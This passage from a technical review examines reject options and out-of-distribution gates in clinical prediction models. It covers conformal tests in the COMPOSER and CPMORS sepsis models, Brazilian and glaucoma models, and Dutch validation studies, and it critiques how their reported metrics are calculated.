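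g(x) is difficult to estimate because it depends on how OOD patients are distributed. A detector that uses only training data implicitly assumes some distribution for them. For example, ranking patients by −log p(x) is the same as ranking them by g(x) if OOD patients are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Whether they are spread evenly depends on the scale of each input, so taking the logarithm of lactate changes the assumption. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from any amount of in-distribution data alone without some assumption about the distributions.

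Both groups suggest adding unlabelled records from live use, which contain a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar patients. A classifier learns to distinguish the mixture from the training data, which gives m(x), the density at x in the mixture divided by the density in the training data. If a share π of the mixture is OOD, then

g(x) = (m(x) − (1 − π)) / π

If a kind of patient is 1.5 times as common in the mixture as in training, and π is 5%, then g(x) is (1.5 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 11.

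The method in *SCOD* estimates π from the same data, which works only if the OOD patients are not a mix of ordinary patients and something else. Franc and colleagues consider this assumption realistic, but it often fails in hospitals, where a newly admitted group may consist mostly of people who resemble the training patients. The method would then treat only the unusual remainder as OOD, which may be what a gate should do anyway. Covariate shift is a more serious problem. If the hospital starts admitting more 80-year-olds, the classifier will flag them as novel even if the risk model predicts well for them.

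The evidence that combined rules work comes from tests on photographs. Using ImageNet, Franc and colleagues measured the area under a curve that equally weights errors on accepted familiar images and the share of OOD images accepted. Across five OOD collections, the combined rule scored 4% to 7% (lower is better), compared with 9% to 17% for confidence alone and 13% to 17% for the density ratio alone. Half of the unlabelled mixture consisted of OOD images from the same collections as the test images.

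Narasimhan and colleagues also compared two combined rules, one that learned from a mixture that included outside data and one that used an existing novelty score and no outside data. The rule that learned from the mixture did better on five of seven collections when the mixture contained the same kind of OOD images as the test, but worse in seven of ten comparisons when it contained a different kind. The second result is more relevant to a hospital, which can't know in advance what its next unfamiliar patients will look like.

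### Three Brazilian datasets

Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, used an explicit cost function to set thresholds for three models built on Brazilian health data. The first predicted which dengue patients would need hospital admission, using 29,920 cases from 2023 for training and 14,345 from early 2024 for testing. The second predicted whether a reviewing doctor would authorise a specialist consultation, using 19,355 requests for training and 2,151 for testing. The third predicted severe COVID-19 from blood tests on admission, using 1,432 patients from one São Paulo hospital for training and 185 from another for testing.

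The system withholds a prediction when the model's confidence, the larger of its two outcome probabilities, is too low. It therefore deals with ambiguity and not novelty, as the paper acknowledges. Before training, the researchers could also remove the "hardest" cases, which several other models tended to get wrong. They then chose how many to remove, and the confidence threshold, by minimising

cost = 4 × (1 − F1) + share rejected + (1 − average confidence)

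F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). Here it is an average over both outcomes. With these weights, a one-point gain in F1 offsets a four-point loss of coverage.

The paper calculates recall only among cases that received a prediction. The last column below is that recall multiplied by the share of positive cases that received a prediction.

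| Dataset and method | Positive cases given a prediction | Recall among those | Share of all positive cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, no rejection | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Dengue, rejection below 0.94 | 58% | 98% | 57% |
| Dengue, hard cases removed, same threshold | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Consultations, no rejection | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Consultations, rejection below 0.82 | 30% | 91% | 28% |
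| Consultations, hard cases removed, same threshold | 92% | 74% | 68% |
| COVID-19, no rejection | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| COVID-19, rejection below 0.88 | 0% | – | 0% |
| COVID-19, hard cases removed, same threshold | 87% | 69% | 60% |

In every dataset, the model with a reject option correctly identifies fewer positive cases than the model without one. That may be acceptable if doctors assess the rest, but for dengue and COVID-19, the recall figures alone wrongly suggest that the model with a reject option identifies more.

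The middle rows for each dataset show little about how well rejection works by itself, because the researchers chose each threshold for the model trained without hard cases and then applied it to the model trained on everyone. For COVID-19, the confidence of the model trained on everyone never reached the 0.88 threshold, so the system withheld every prediction. A threshold is only meaningful for the model it was chosen for, so a hospital that retrains its model has to set the threshold again.

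Removing hard cases also made the COVID-19 model more confident without making it more accurate. Average confidence on the test patients rose from 71% to 94%, while accuracy, worked out from the published recall figures, stayed at about 70%. The new model was therefore overconfident, whereas the original model's confidence had matched its accuracy. This is a poor result for a risk model, whose output is a probability. The cost function encourages overconfidence because it rewards confidence whether or not the predictions are right. Replacing average confidence with the Brier score in the cost function would avoid this.

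Valeriano and colleagues report that the consultation model is in a closely monitored beta phase in Brazil's public health system.

### A glaucoma model with two cut-offs

In *Two Machine Learning Models to Economize Glaucoma Screening Programs*, Hitzl, Lenzhofer and colleagues (2025) accepted much lower coverage in return for making no errors. Their neural network uses age, eye pressure and measurements of the optic nerve to predict whether an eye will go ten years without open-angle glaucoma or treatment to lower eye pressure. The data come from a screening programme in Salzburg that examined 6,889 people, of whom 585 had complete records after about 11 years. Of the 585 eyes, 41 (7%) developed glaucoma or needed treatment.

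The network has two cut-offs on its predicted probability and withholds predictions between them. It made no prediction for 332 eyes (57%), and all 253 of its predictions were correct. A logistic regression also missed no cases but left 69% of eyes without a prediction. Without the reject option, 93.5% of the network's "stays healthy" predictions were correct, barely above the 93.0% of eyes that stayed healthy.

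All 41 eyes with the event were among the 332 without a prediction, so every prediction the model released was "stays healthy". The model can rule out glaucoma for some people, and its accuracy among released predictions is 100%, but it predicted none of the events. Neither figure describes the programme well, because patients without a prediction still see a glaucoma specialist. Rejection therefore leaves them no worse off than current practice, and the 43% who get a prediction could skip visits. In a sepsis model, however, the same coverage would leave most of a ward without alerts.

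The data do not fully support the claim that these patients can "safely" leave screening. With no errors in 253 predictions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% limit). Those 253 also include eyes from the training sample, which the researchers used to choose the cut-offs. The separate test sample had 117 eyes. If the model made predictions for 43% of them, it made about 50 correct predictions on independent data. That is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%, close to the 7% of all eyes that had the event. Hitzl and colleagues plan to validate the model at other university eye clinics.

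## Conformal tests in two sepsis models

The previous section set a gate's threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar patients' scores. A conformal test does nearly the same, but adds a small correction that puts an exact limit on the average false rejection rate if the new patient and the familiar ones meet a condition called exchangeability. Two published sepsis models use conformal methods. COMPOSER uses them to reject patients whose data look unfamiliar, while CPMORS uses them to test which outcomes are plausible for a patient and flag ambiguous cases.

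### Ranking a patient among reference cases

The test needs a set of n reference cases, which are familiar patients whose data did not go into training the detector. The detector gives each of them a strangeness score, which is the same thing as an OOD score, and then scores the new patient. The conformal p-value is

p = (number of reference cases at least as strange as the new patient + 1) / (n + 1)

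Suppose there are 99 reference cases and 3 of them are at least as strange as the new patient. Then p = (3 + 1) / 100 = 0.04. A 5% test rejects when p is 0.05 or less, so it rejects this patient. If 5 reference cases had been at least as strange, p would have been 0.06 and the patient would have received a prediction.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the reference cases, they are equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The test rejects the five most unusual places, so it wrongly rejects such a patient 5% of the time. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) states the general result that, for such a patient, p is at or below any chosen level α with probability at most α.

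The "+1" counts the new patient, who is also ranked. Without it, a 5% test with 20 reference cases would reject a patient in either of the two strangest of 21 places, a false rejection rate of 9.5%. With 1,000 reference cases, the rate would be 5.1%, so the correction matters mainly for small sets. With the correction, a 5% test cannot reject anyone if the reference set is very small. With 18 cases, for example, the lowest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053.

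The limit holds for any score, even a useless one. A detector that assigned scores at random would reject 5% of familiar patients and only 5% of unfamiliar ones.

### What the guarantee requires

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a set of cases as exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Patients drawn independently from one population meet this condition, but hospital data often don't. The reference cases may come from another hospital, or from last year, before the laboratory bought a new analyser. They may also include many hourly records from the same few patients. Records from the same patient resemble one another, so a new patient's record is more likely to look strange than the formula assumes.

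When exchangeability fails, the 5% limit no longer applies, and the test may reject far more patients, including many for whom the risk model works well.

Even when the condition holds, the limit applies to an average over all the reference sets a hospital might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set. With 99 reference cases, the actual false rejection rate for a particular set usually lies between about 2% and 10%.

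The same uncertainty affects individual patients. *Beyond Validity* (2026) gives a formula in which the number of reference cases at least as strange as a given patient follows a binomial distribution. If a patient is stranger than 97% of the familiar population, each reference case has a 3% chance of being at least as strange. With 99 reference cases, the test would reject this patient for about 82% of possible reference sets. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that keep false rejections of familiar patients within the limit for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, but the adjusted test may catch fewer unfamiliar patients.

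Sharing one reference set also causes problems when staff combine p-values, for example to check whether a month's patients as a whole have changed. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent, but a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance distorts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that when both groups are large and the month has three times as many patients as the reference set, a nominal 5% test gives a false signal about 20% of the time.

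The contents of the reference set matter too. Bashari and colleagues tested reference sets in which 5% of the cases were outliers, aiming for a false rejection rate of 1%. They averaged the results over six image datasets, and three tabular datasets showed a similar pattern.

| Reference set | False rejection rate | Outliers caught, relative to the uncleaned set |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.4% | 1.0 |
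| Strangest 5% removed | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 strangest checked by a person, only true outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| No outliers at all (ideal) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Outliers in the reference set make new patients look less strange, so the test rejects too few of them. Automatically removing the strangest cases makes it reject too many, because some of those cases are familiar ones that happen to have high scores. It would be safer for a hospital to have a clinician review the 50 strangest reference records and delete only those outside the model's scope.

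### COMPOSER step by step

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. The network makes a new prediction every hour from 40 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and age.

The network starts by reducing the weight of old measurements. Each value, in SDs from the training mean, is multiplied by

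weight = 2 / (1 + exp(α² × hours since measurement / 24))

The network learns a separate α for each variable, starting from 1. With α at 1, a new measurement has a weight of 1, which falls to 0.54 after 24 hours and 0.24 after 48 hours. A lactate 2 SDs above the mean therefore counts as 1.1 SDs above it a day later. This weighting lets the network account for the age of a measurement without learning directly from how often staff take measurements, which depends on local habits as well as on how ill the patient is.

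An encoder, a single-layer neural network, then compresses the record into 40 numbers. The gate compares these numbers with two reference sets of equal size from the training data, one from hours labelled septic and one from hours labelled non-septic. Shashikumar and colleagues selected records for these sets by limiting how much data a record could be missing and how wrong the model's prediction for it could be. They tried different limits and kept those that gave the best F2 score, a measure that counts missed cases more heavily than false alarms.

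The strangeness score uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

strangeness of a case = −(sum of its cosine similarities to all the other cases)

Suppose each record has only two numbers, the reference cases are (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the new patient is (2, −1). The reference cases have a similarity of 0.99 to each other. The new patient has a similarity of 0 to (1, 2) and 0.12 to (2, 3). The strangeness scores are −0.99 for (1, 2), −1.12 for (2, 3) and −0.12 for the new patient, who has the highest score and is therefore the strangest of the three.

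COMPOSER computes one p-value against each reference set and makes a prediction if either exceeds 0.05. Otherwise it labels the hour "indeterminate". Its formula leaves out the "+1", so the new patient in this example would get a p-value of 0 instead of 1/3. The difference is negligible with large reference sets.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which is a more serious weakness. An encoded record of (10, 20) gets the same score as (1, 2). The gate therefore cannot detect an input error that multiplies every encoded number by ten, so COMPOSER still needs range checks on the raw values. The gate is also less independent of the risk model than the separated design in the first section, because it shares the sepsis predictor's encoder and the predictor's errors helped to determine the reference sets.

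### Results in six cohorts

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital. They trained the model on 80% of the main San Diego cohorts and tested it on the rest, on later San Diego patients and on Emory patients. They set the alert threshold to find 80% of septic hours in the training data.

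| Test cohort | Patients | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | False alarms per 100 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, intensive care | 3,406 | 0.953 | 38.0% | 3.1 |
| San Diego, intensive care, later period | 3,596 | 0.953 | 35.5% | 2.9 |
| Emory, intensive care | 45,812 | 0.925 | 24.3% | 4.3 |
| San Diego, emergency | 19,807 | 0.945 | 20.1% | 4.2 |
| San Diego, emergency, later period | 19,945 | 0.940 | 20.8% | 4.7 |
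| Emory, emergency | 330,299 | 0.938 | 13.4% | 3.8 |

The gate accepted 75% to 86% of hourly windows, depending on the cohort. It rejected non-septic windows about twice as often as septic ones:

| | Non-septic windows rejected | Septic windows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care cohorts | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency cohorts | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER runs every hour, so a patient with a rejected window usually still gets a prediction at another hour. In the median cohort, the gate rejected every septic window for 1.1% of septic patients. COMPOSER raised at least one alert during the septic period for 90% to 96% of septic patients, so most of those without an alert had received at least one prediction that was too low to trigger an alert.

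### Why the gate rejects more than 5%

A test at the 5% level should reject at most about 5% of familiar patients. COMPOSER's test should reject even fewer, because it rejects only patients who appear to differ from both reference sets. But it rejected at least 24.6% of non-septic windows in every intensive care cohort. One cohort was a random sample of patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so a new hospital or a later period can't explain its high rate.

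False rejections probably exceeded the target because of how the researchers chose the reference sets, although this is an inference and not a finding of the study. They kept records with few gaps and small prediction errors, so an ordinary record that has many missing values, or that the model predicts poorly, will look unusual in comparison. The automatic trimming in Bashari and colleagues' experiments was similar, and it also pushed false rejections above the target.

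The selection effect could be large enough to explain the observed rejection rates. If the selection excluded the strangest 20% of familiar records, a 5% test would reject that 20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%, or 24% in total. If it excluded the strangest 10%, the test would reject 14.5%. These figures are close to the observed rates for non-septic windows in intensive care and emergency departments. The encoder was also trained on the data that supplied the reference cases, which may make new patients look even stranger.

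Shashikumar and colleagues made this selection so that the gate would accept only data resembling the training examples on which the model had performed well. That may be a sensible aim, but a hospital using COMPOSER should measure the false rejection rate on its own patients rather than assume that the 0.05 setting makes it 5%.

### Fewer false alarms than a plain network

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 4.3 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, 85.5% fewer than the 29.6 raised by a plain neural network. In the emergency department, the rates were 3.8 and 17.2, a reduction of 78%.

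These comparisons do not isolate the gate's effect. The plain network lacked both the gate and the layer that reduces the weight of old measurements. COMPOSER's training settings also list a domain classifier, which developers normally use to make a network's internal representation similar across hospitals. Any of these differences could have reduced false alarms. To measure the gate's contribution, the researchers would have had to run COMPOSER with and without the gate at the same alert threshold.

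The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Shashikumar and colleagues report that 23.0% of the plain network's alerts in Emory's intensive care units were correct, almost the same as COMPOSER's 24.3%. If the two models found equally many septic hours, COMPOSER would have raised only 7% fewer false alarms. Only 3% of the hours were septic, so if a model raised 29.6 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, at most about 9% of its alerts could be correct, even if it alerted in every septic hour. The researchers must have counted alarms differently for the two measures, which makes the size of the reduction in false alarms uncertain.

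In the later San Diego intensive care cohort, COMPOSER raised 2.9 false alarms per 100 patient-hours, compared with 13.2 for the commercial alert from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. In the emergency department, the rates were nearly equal, at 4.7 for COMPOSER and 5.0 for Epic, but a larger share of the Epic alerts were correct (35.9% against 20.8%).

### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

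COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When its score exceeded the threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month in total, and they answered just over half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They fitted a time-series model to the earlier months, adjusting for season, age, severity of illness, COVID-19 and other factors, and used it to predict what would have happened without COMPOSER.

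| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (95% interval 9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |

Observed mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, which corresponds to 22 additional survivors. More than half of this difference comes from the time-series model's prediction that mortality would rise. Compared with the earlier period, mortality fell by 0.8 points, or about 9 deaths. A rise was plausible because the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but 23 months of data allow only a weak estimate of a seasonal pattern.

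Mortality fell significantly at the urban "safety net" hospital but did not change significantly at the specialist academic centre. Both departments adopted COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that staff training and greater attention to sepsis could account for some of the improvement.

Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show whether the gate helped. No group of patients received COMPOSER's predictions without the gate, and the paper does not report how often the gate rejected a case or what happened to the patients it rejected. The study also followed only patients with sepsis, so it could not measure harm from false alarms, which the gate was meant to reduce.

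According to UC San Diego's *Study: AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis, Saves Lives*, the hospital later extended COMPOSER beyond the emergency departments. According to the 2021 paper, the model was not optimised for inpatient wards outside intensive care, where staff take measurements less often. Rejection rates from those wards would help test the gate. The 2021 paper also leaves open how staff should treat an "indeterminate" result, which a later section discusses.

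### A language model for borderline scores

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) adds a step for ambiguous risk scores. The gate still rejects unfamiliar cases, and the system still alerts if the score is above 0.75. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model (Mixtral 8x7B, an old model by 2026 standards) searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, chest pain or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it. The system alerts if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

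The researchers tested this version on emergency patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once. The later test used silent mode, meaning the system ran on live data but staff did not see its alerts.

| | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct | False alarms per 100 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023, with language model | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.87 |
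| May–June 2024, COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 3.4 |
| May–June 2024, with language model | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.86 |

The counting rule favours the new version. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and severe sepsis was among the top five diagnoses, but as false only if the patient did not have sepsis and severe sepsis ranked first. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without sepsis, the model could therefore raise an alert that nurses had to respond to but that did not count as false. The true share of correct alerts is probably lower than 52.9%.

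Asking the language model directly whether a patient had sepsis worked much worse: sensitivity was 34.4%, and 35.1% of alerts were correct. The extra step seems useful for borderline patients, but it doesn't help those the gate rejects. The study has no separate results for them.

### CPMORS and conformal prediction of the outcome

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality Risk*, used the same ranking method in CPMORS, a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will die in hospital, using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care. CPMORS tests each possible outcome in turn, rather than whether the patient's measurements look familiar.

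To test whether death is a plausible outcome for a new patient, CPMORS compares the patient with reference patients who died. If nearly all of them had a higher predicted risk than the new patient, the p-value for death is low and CPMORS rules out death. It tests survival the same way, using reference patients who survived. At a 95% confidence level, it keeps every outcome with a p-value above 0.05. In an example from the paper, the p-values are 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death, so CPMORS keeps both outcomes.

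| Confidence level | Outcomes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Survive and die | Flagged for a clinician |
| 85% | Survive | Predicts survival |
| 60% | None | Empty set |

The confidence level limits how often CPMORS rules out the true outcome. At 90%, this should happen for at most 10% of patients. Because CPMORS uses separate reference groups for survivors and non-survivors, the limit should hold within each group. Keeping both outcomes for a patient never counts as an error.

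Yang and colleagues developed the model on 16,746 patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston intensive care database, and tested it on another 4,187 from the same hospital and 10,362 from eICU. Its AUROC was 0.858 on the Boston test patients and 0.800 on the eICU patients. The next table reports their results as coverage and selective risk. It counts a prediction as withheld when the prediction set contains both outcomes.

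| Confidence level | Boston: coverage | Boston: selective risk | eICU: coverage | eICU: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 13.1% | 6.9% |
| 95% | 50.5% | 9.9% | 37.3% | 14.0% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 14.8% | 61.4% | 19.2% |
| 85% | 82.9% | 17.6% | 76.9% | 22.3% |

At the 90% level, CPMORS ruled out the true outcome for 10.5% of Boston patients and 11.8% of eICU patients, close to the intended 10%. A clinician who sees a single predicted outcome is likely to care about the error rate among such predictions, which was 14.8% in Boston and 19.2% in eICU. This error rate depended heavily on which outcome was predicted. "Survive" predictions were correct 96% of the time in Boston and 95% in eICU, but "die" predictions were correct only 52% and 46% of the time. "90% confidence" therefore does not mean that a patient predicted to die has a 90% chance of dying.

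Yang and colleagues' comparison of CPMORS with the model's ordinary predictions is misleading. They report that without conformal prediction, the model was wrong for 34.6% of Boston patients and 43.8% of eICU patients. But they had set the model's threshold so that its error rate among patients who died matched that of CPMORS. Because the model had to decide for every patient, it wrongly predicted death for 39% of Boston survivors and 50% of eICU survivors. A different threshold would have missed more deaths but given a much lower overall error rate. Predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for only about 17% of patients in each database.

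The limit also failed at the highest setting, 99.9% confidence, where CPMORS should have ruled out the true outcome for at most 0.1% of patients but did so for 1.1% in Boston, possibly because the researchers also used the reference patients to tune the model, so those patients were not fully exchangeable with new ones. The eICU data come from a different set of hospitals, so there is no reason to expect exchangeability there. The nearly correct error rate in eICU at 90% confidence is encouraging, but the theory does not guarantee it.

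Yang and colleagues suggest that CPMORS can flag patients who differ from the training data, and that an empty prediction set typically indicates such a patient. CPMORS produced no empty sets in either database at any of the four levels, although 93 of its 103 inputs differed significantly between the databases. In the 2023 benchmark described earlier, an autoencoder separated the same two databases almost perfectly.

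CPMORS uses only the predicted risk to measure how unusual a patient is. At a given confidence level, it includes "survive" in the prediction set of every patient whose risk is below a threshold a, and "die" in the set of every patient whose risk is above a threshold b. Patients between the two thresholds get both outcomes if b is lower than a, and an empty set if a is lower than b, so the two results cannot occur at the same confidence level. Many patients got both outcomes at each of the four levels, so even a patient with impossible measurements could not have received an empty set.

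CPMORS therefore flags patients with intermediate risk, not unfamiliar ones. Among Boston survivors, flagged patients spent a median of 89 hours in intensive care, compared with 55 hours for the others, which suggests that the flagged patients were sicker. An unfamiliar patient with a low predicted risk, like the infant in the first section, would get the prediction "survive" and no flag. To catch such patients, a hospital would need to run an out-of-distribution gate on the inputs before CPMORS.

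## Testing whether rejection makes predictions safer

A gate makes the remaining predictions safer only if the patients it rejects would have received worse predictions than the patients it accepts. Detection benchmarks can't show this because they measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar patients, not how well the risk model predicts for them. Two Dutch studies have used health records to measure how prediction performance varies with OOD score. Both found worse performance among the most unfamiliar patients, but in one, a higher death rate may explain part of the difference. In the other, the drop for models used at a new hospital appeared mainly in the top 1% of OOD scores.

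### A test of the whole system

The team first freezes the risk model, the detector and the threshold, then tests them on patients from a hospital or period not used to develop any of them. The software records a prediction and an OOD score for every patient, including those the gate would reject, because the team most needs to check the predictions for rejected patients. Old records or silent running, in which doctors don't see the predictions, work best, because if doctors see a high predicted risk and prevent the death, a good prediction will look wrong.

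Once outcomes are known, the team groups patients by OOD score, for example into tenths with the top 1% shown separately. For each group, it reports calibration and discrimination (how well the model ranks patients, usually as an AUROC). The threshold should depend on whether predictions deteriorate gradually or only at the highest scores, which comparing only accepted and rejected patients would not show.

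The team then compares the gate with two simpler rules that reject the same number of patients. The first rejects patients at random, and repeating it 1,000 times shows how large a gain could arise by chance. The second rejects the patients for whom the model's confidence is lowest. Because this second rule needs no detector, a gate is worth building only if it performs better or at least catches different errors.

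Testing whether rejection makes predictions safer is difficult when outcomes are rare. If a gate rejects 100 of 2,000 patients and three of the rejected patients die, an AUROC of 0.70 in that group would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 1.

### When correct predictions look worse

If a patient's true risk is p and the model predicts exactly p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

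Even when a predicted risk is correct, its expected squared error rises with risk up to 50%, so a good model has a higher Brier score among sicker patients. Predicting the group's average risk for every patient gives a Brier score of 0.029 in a group where 3% die and 0.074 in a group where 8% die. Unfamiliar patients are often sicker than average, so a gate that rejects them will tend to lower the Brier score among the remaining patients even if nothing is wrong with the predictions for those it rejects.

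Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, correct for this by dividing each group's Brier score by the score from predicting that group's average for everyone in it. A ratio of 1 means the model does no better than the average. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For example, a group of 1,000 patients might include 800 with a 2% risk of death, 150 with a 10% risk and 50 with a 40% risk. The model gives every patient exactly the right risk, and a rule rejects the 50 at highest risk.

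| | All 1,000 | 950 accepted | 50 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.240 |
| Brier score divided by that of the group average | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Deaths predicted | 51 | 31 | 20 |
| Deaths observed | 51 | 31 | 20 |

Three measures make the rejected group look worse, although the model is perfect. The AUROC is 0.50 because all 50 patients have the same risk, so there is no difference in risk to rank them by. Only the comparison of predicted with observed deaths correctly shows that the model's predictions are no worse for this group.

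If 35 of the 50 had died instead of 20, the predictions would have been wrong, and the group's Brier score would have been 0.30. The expected score if the predictions are correct is 0.24, the average of p(1 − p). A team can calculate this expected score for any group and check whether the observed score is clearly higher.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions. A model that gives every member of a group the group's average risk is calibrated, but it doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. To find out whether better predictions were possible, the team can compare the model with one trained on patients similar to those in the group. Because the team tests both models on the same patients, a difference in performance can't come from the mix of risks in the group.

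### Heart-valve patients in five Dutch hospitals

In their 2026 paper on external validation, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the Netherlands Heart Registration, which collects data on heart procedures from all Dutch hospitals. Their logistic regression model predicts death within 30 days of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, in which doctors replace a narrowed heart valve through a catheter. They took the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 in total between 2013 and 2023, and left each one out in turn. They trained the model on 80% of the patients from the other four hospitals and used the remaining 20% for internal validation.

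An autoencoder scored how unfamiliar each patient was. The researchers classified patients as out-of-distribution if they scored above the 90th percentile of the development data, so a gate with this threshold would reject about 10% of familiar patients.

| Hospital left out | Patients | Died within 30 days | Share of patients who were OOD | Rise in Brier score with OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
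| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Substantial | More pronounced |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | Small | Less pronounced |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Small | More pronounced |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Substantial | More pronounced, with a jump in the top tenth |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Substantial | Less pronounced |

The Brier score was markedly worse in the OOD group at all five hospitals, so the gate did better than random rejection by this measure. The study did not compare the gate with rejecting low-confidence predictions.

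The difference in Brier scores depends on how many OOD patients died as well as on how good the predictions were. The model's inputs include uncommon signs of severe illness, such as a critical condition before the procedure (0.3% of patients) and a recent heart attack (1.8%), and an autoencoder tends to reconstruct uncommon values badly. The OOD groups therefore probably had higher death rates, which would have raised their Brier scores even if the predicted risks were accurate.

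An appendix repeats the comparison with AUROC and again reports a difference in performance between the groups. This is better evidence, because a higher death rate alone doesn't lower an AUROC. But the groups are small. If a tenth of Hospital 2's patients were OOD and 5% of those patients died, the AUROC would be based on 11 deaths and have a margin of error of about ±0.18. Neither measure shows whether the model's predicted risks were too high or too low for OOD patients, which a hospital would need to know to correct them.

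The researchers also reweighted each left-out hospital's patients to resemble the development data. This shrank or removed the gap between internal and external Brier scores for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, and they concluded that the model remains reliable for patients like those it was trained on. Differences in death rates also make this result harder to interpret. At Hospital 4, 3.9% of patients died, compared with 3.1% at the other four. A model that always predicted the average death rate would have a Brier score of 0.037 at Hospital 4 and 0.030 at the others. If reweighting gives less weight to sicker patients, it will narrow the gap whether or not the model predicts badly for them.

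The gap remained at Hospital 5. Mortality there was 2.8% even after reweighting, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, so the paper suggests that the relationship between inputs and death may be different at Hospital 5, which would be concept shift. A lower death rate should improve the Brier score, so a worse score at Hospital 5 is a stronger warning than a worse score at Hospital 4.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues would run the model unchanged at Hospitals 2 and 3, with a detector to flag the few OOD patients, and adapt it for Hospitals 1, 4 and 5. That seems sensible whatever the cause of the higher Brier scores. At Hospital 5, doctors reached the heart through the femoral artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. If that difference is why the detector flags its patients, a gate would withhold predictions from many people who received the hospital's usual care.

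### Readmission to intensive care

Pacmed Critical is commercial software that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. It predicts the risk of readmission or death within seven days of discharge, and three Dutch hospitals use locally trained versions. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), Dam, de Bruin and colleagues tested how well such models transfer between hospitals, using 44,837 patients from Amsterdam UMC, OLVG and Maasstad. They trained one model at each hospital and a pooled model on OLVG and Maasstad, and did not recalibrate any of them for a new site.

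Cardiac surgery patients account for much of what the study found. They made up about half of the patients at Amsterdam UMC and 60% at OLVG, while Maasstad does not perform cardiac surgery. The table shows results for patients at Amsterdam UMC, where 2.2% of the cardiac surgery group and 9.2% of the others were readmitted or died.

| Model trained at | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, cardiac surgery | AUROC, others | Average predicted risk, cardiac surgery | Average predicted risk, others |
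|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.681 | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Maasstad | 0.697 | 0.709 | 0.669 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.661 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| OLVG and Maasstad | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.666 | 6.8% | 9.3% |

The OLVG model's AUROC was 6 points below the local model's when all patients were analyzed together, but only about 2 points below when cardiac surgery patients and other patients were analyzed separately. Most of the gap came from comparisons between patients in different groups. The other patients' risk was about four times that of the cardiac surgery patients, but the OLVG model predicted a risk only 1.3 times as high.

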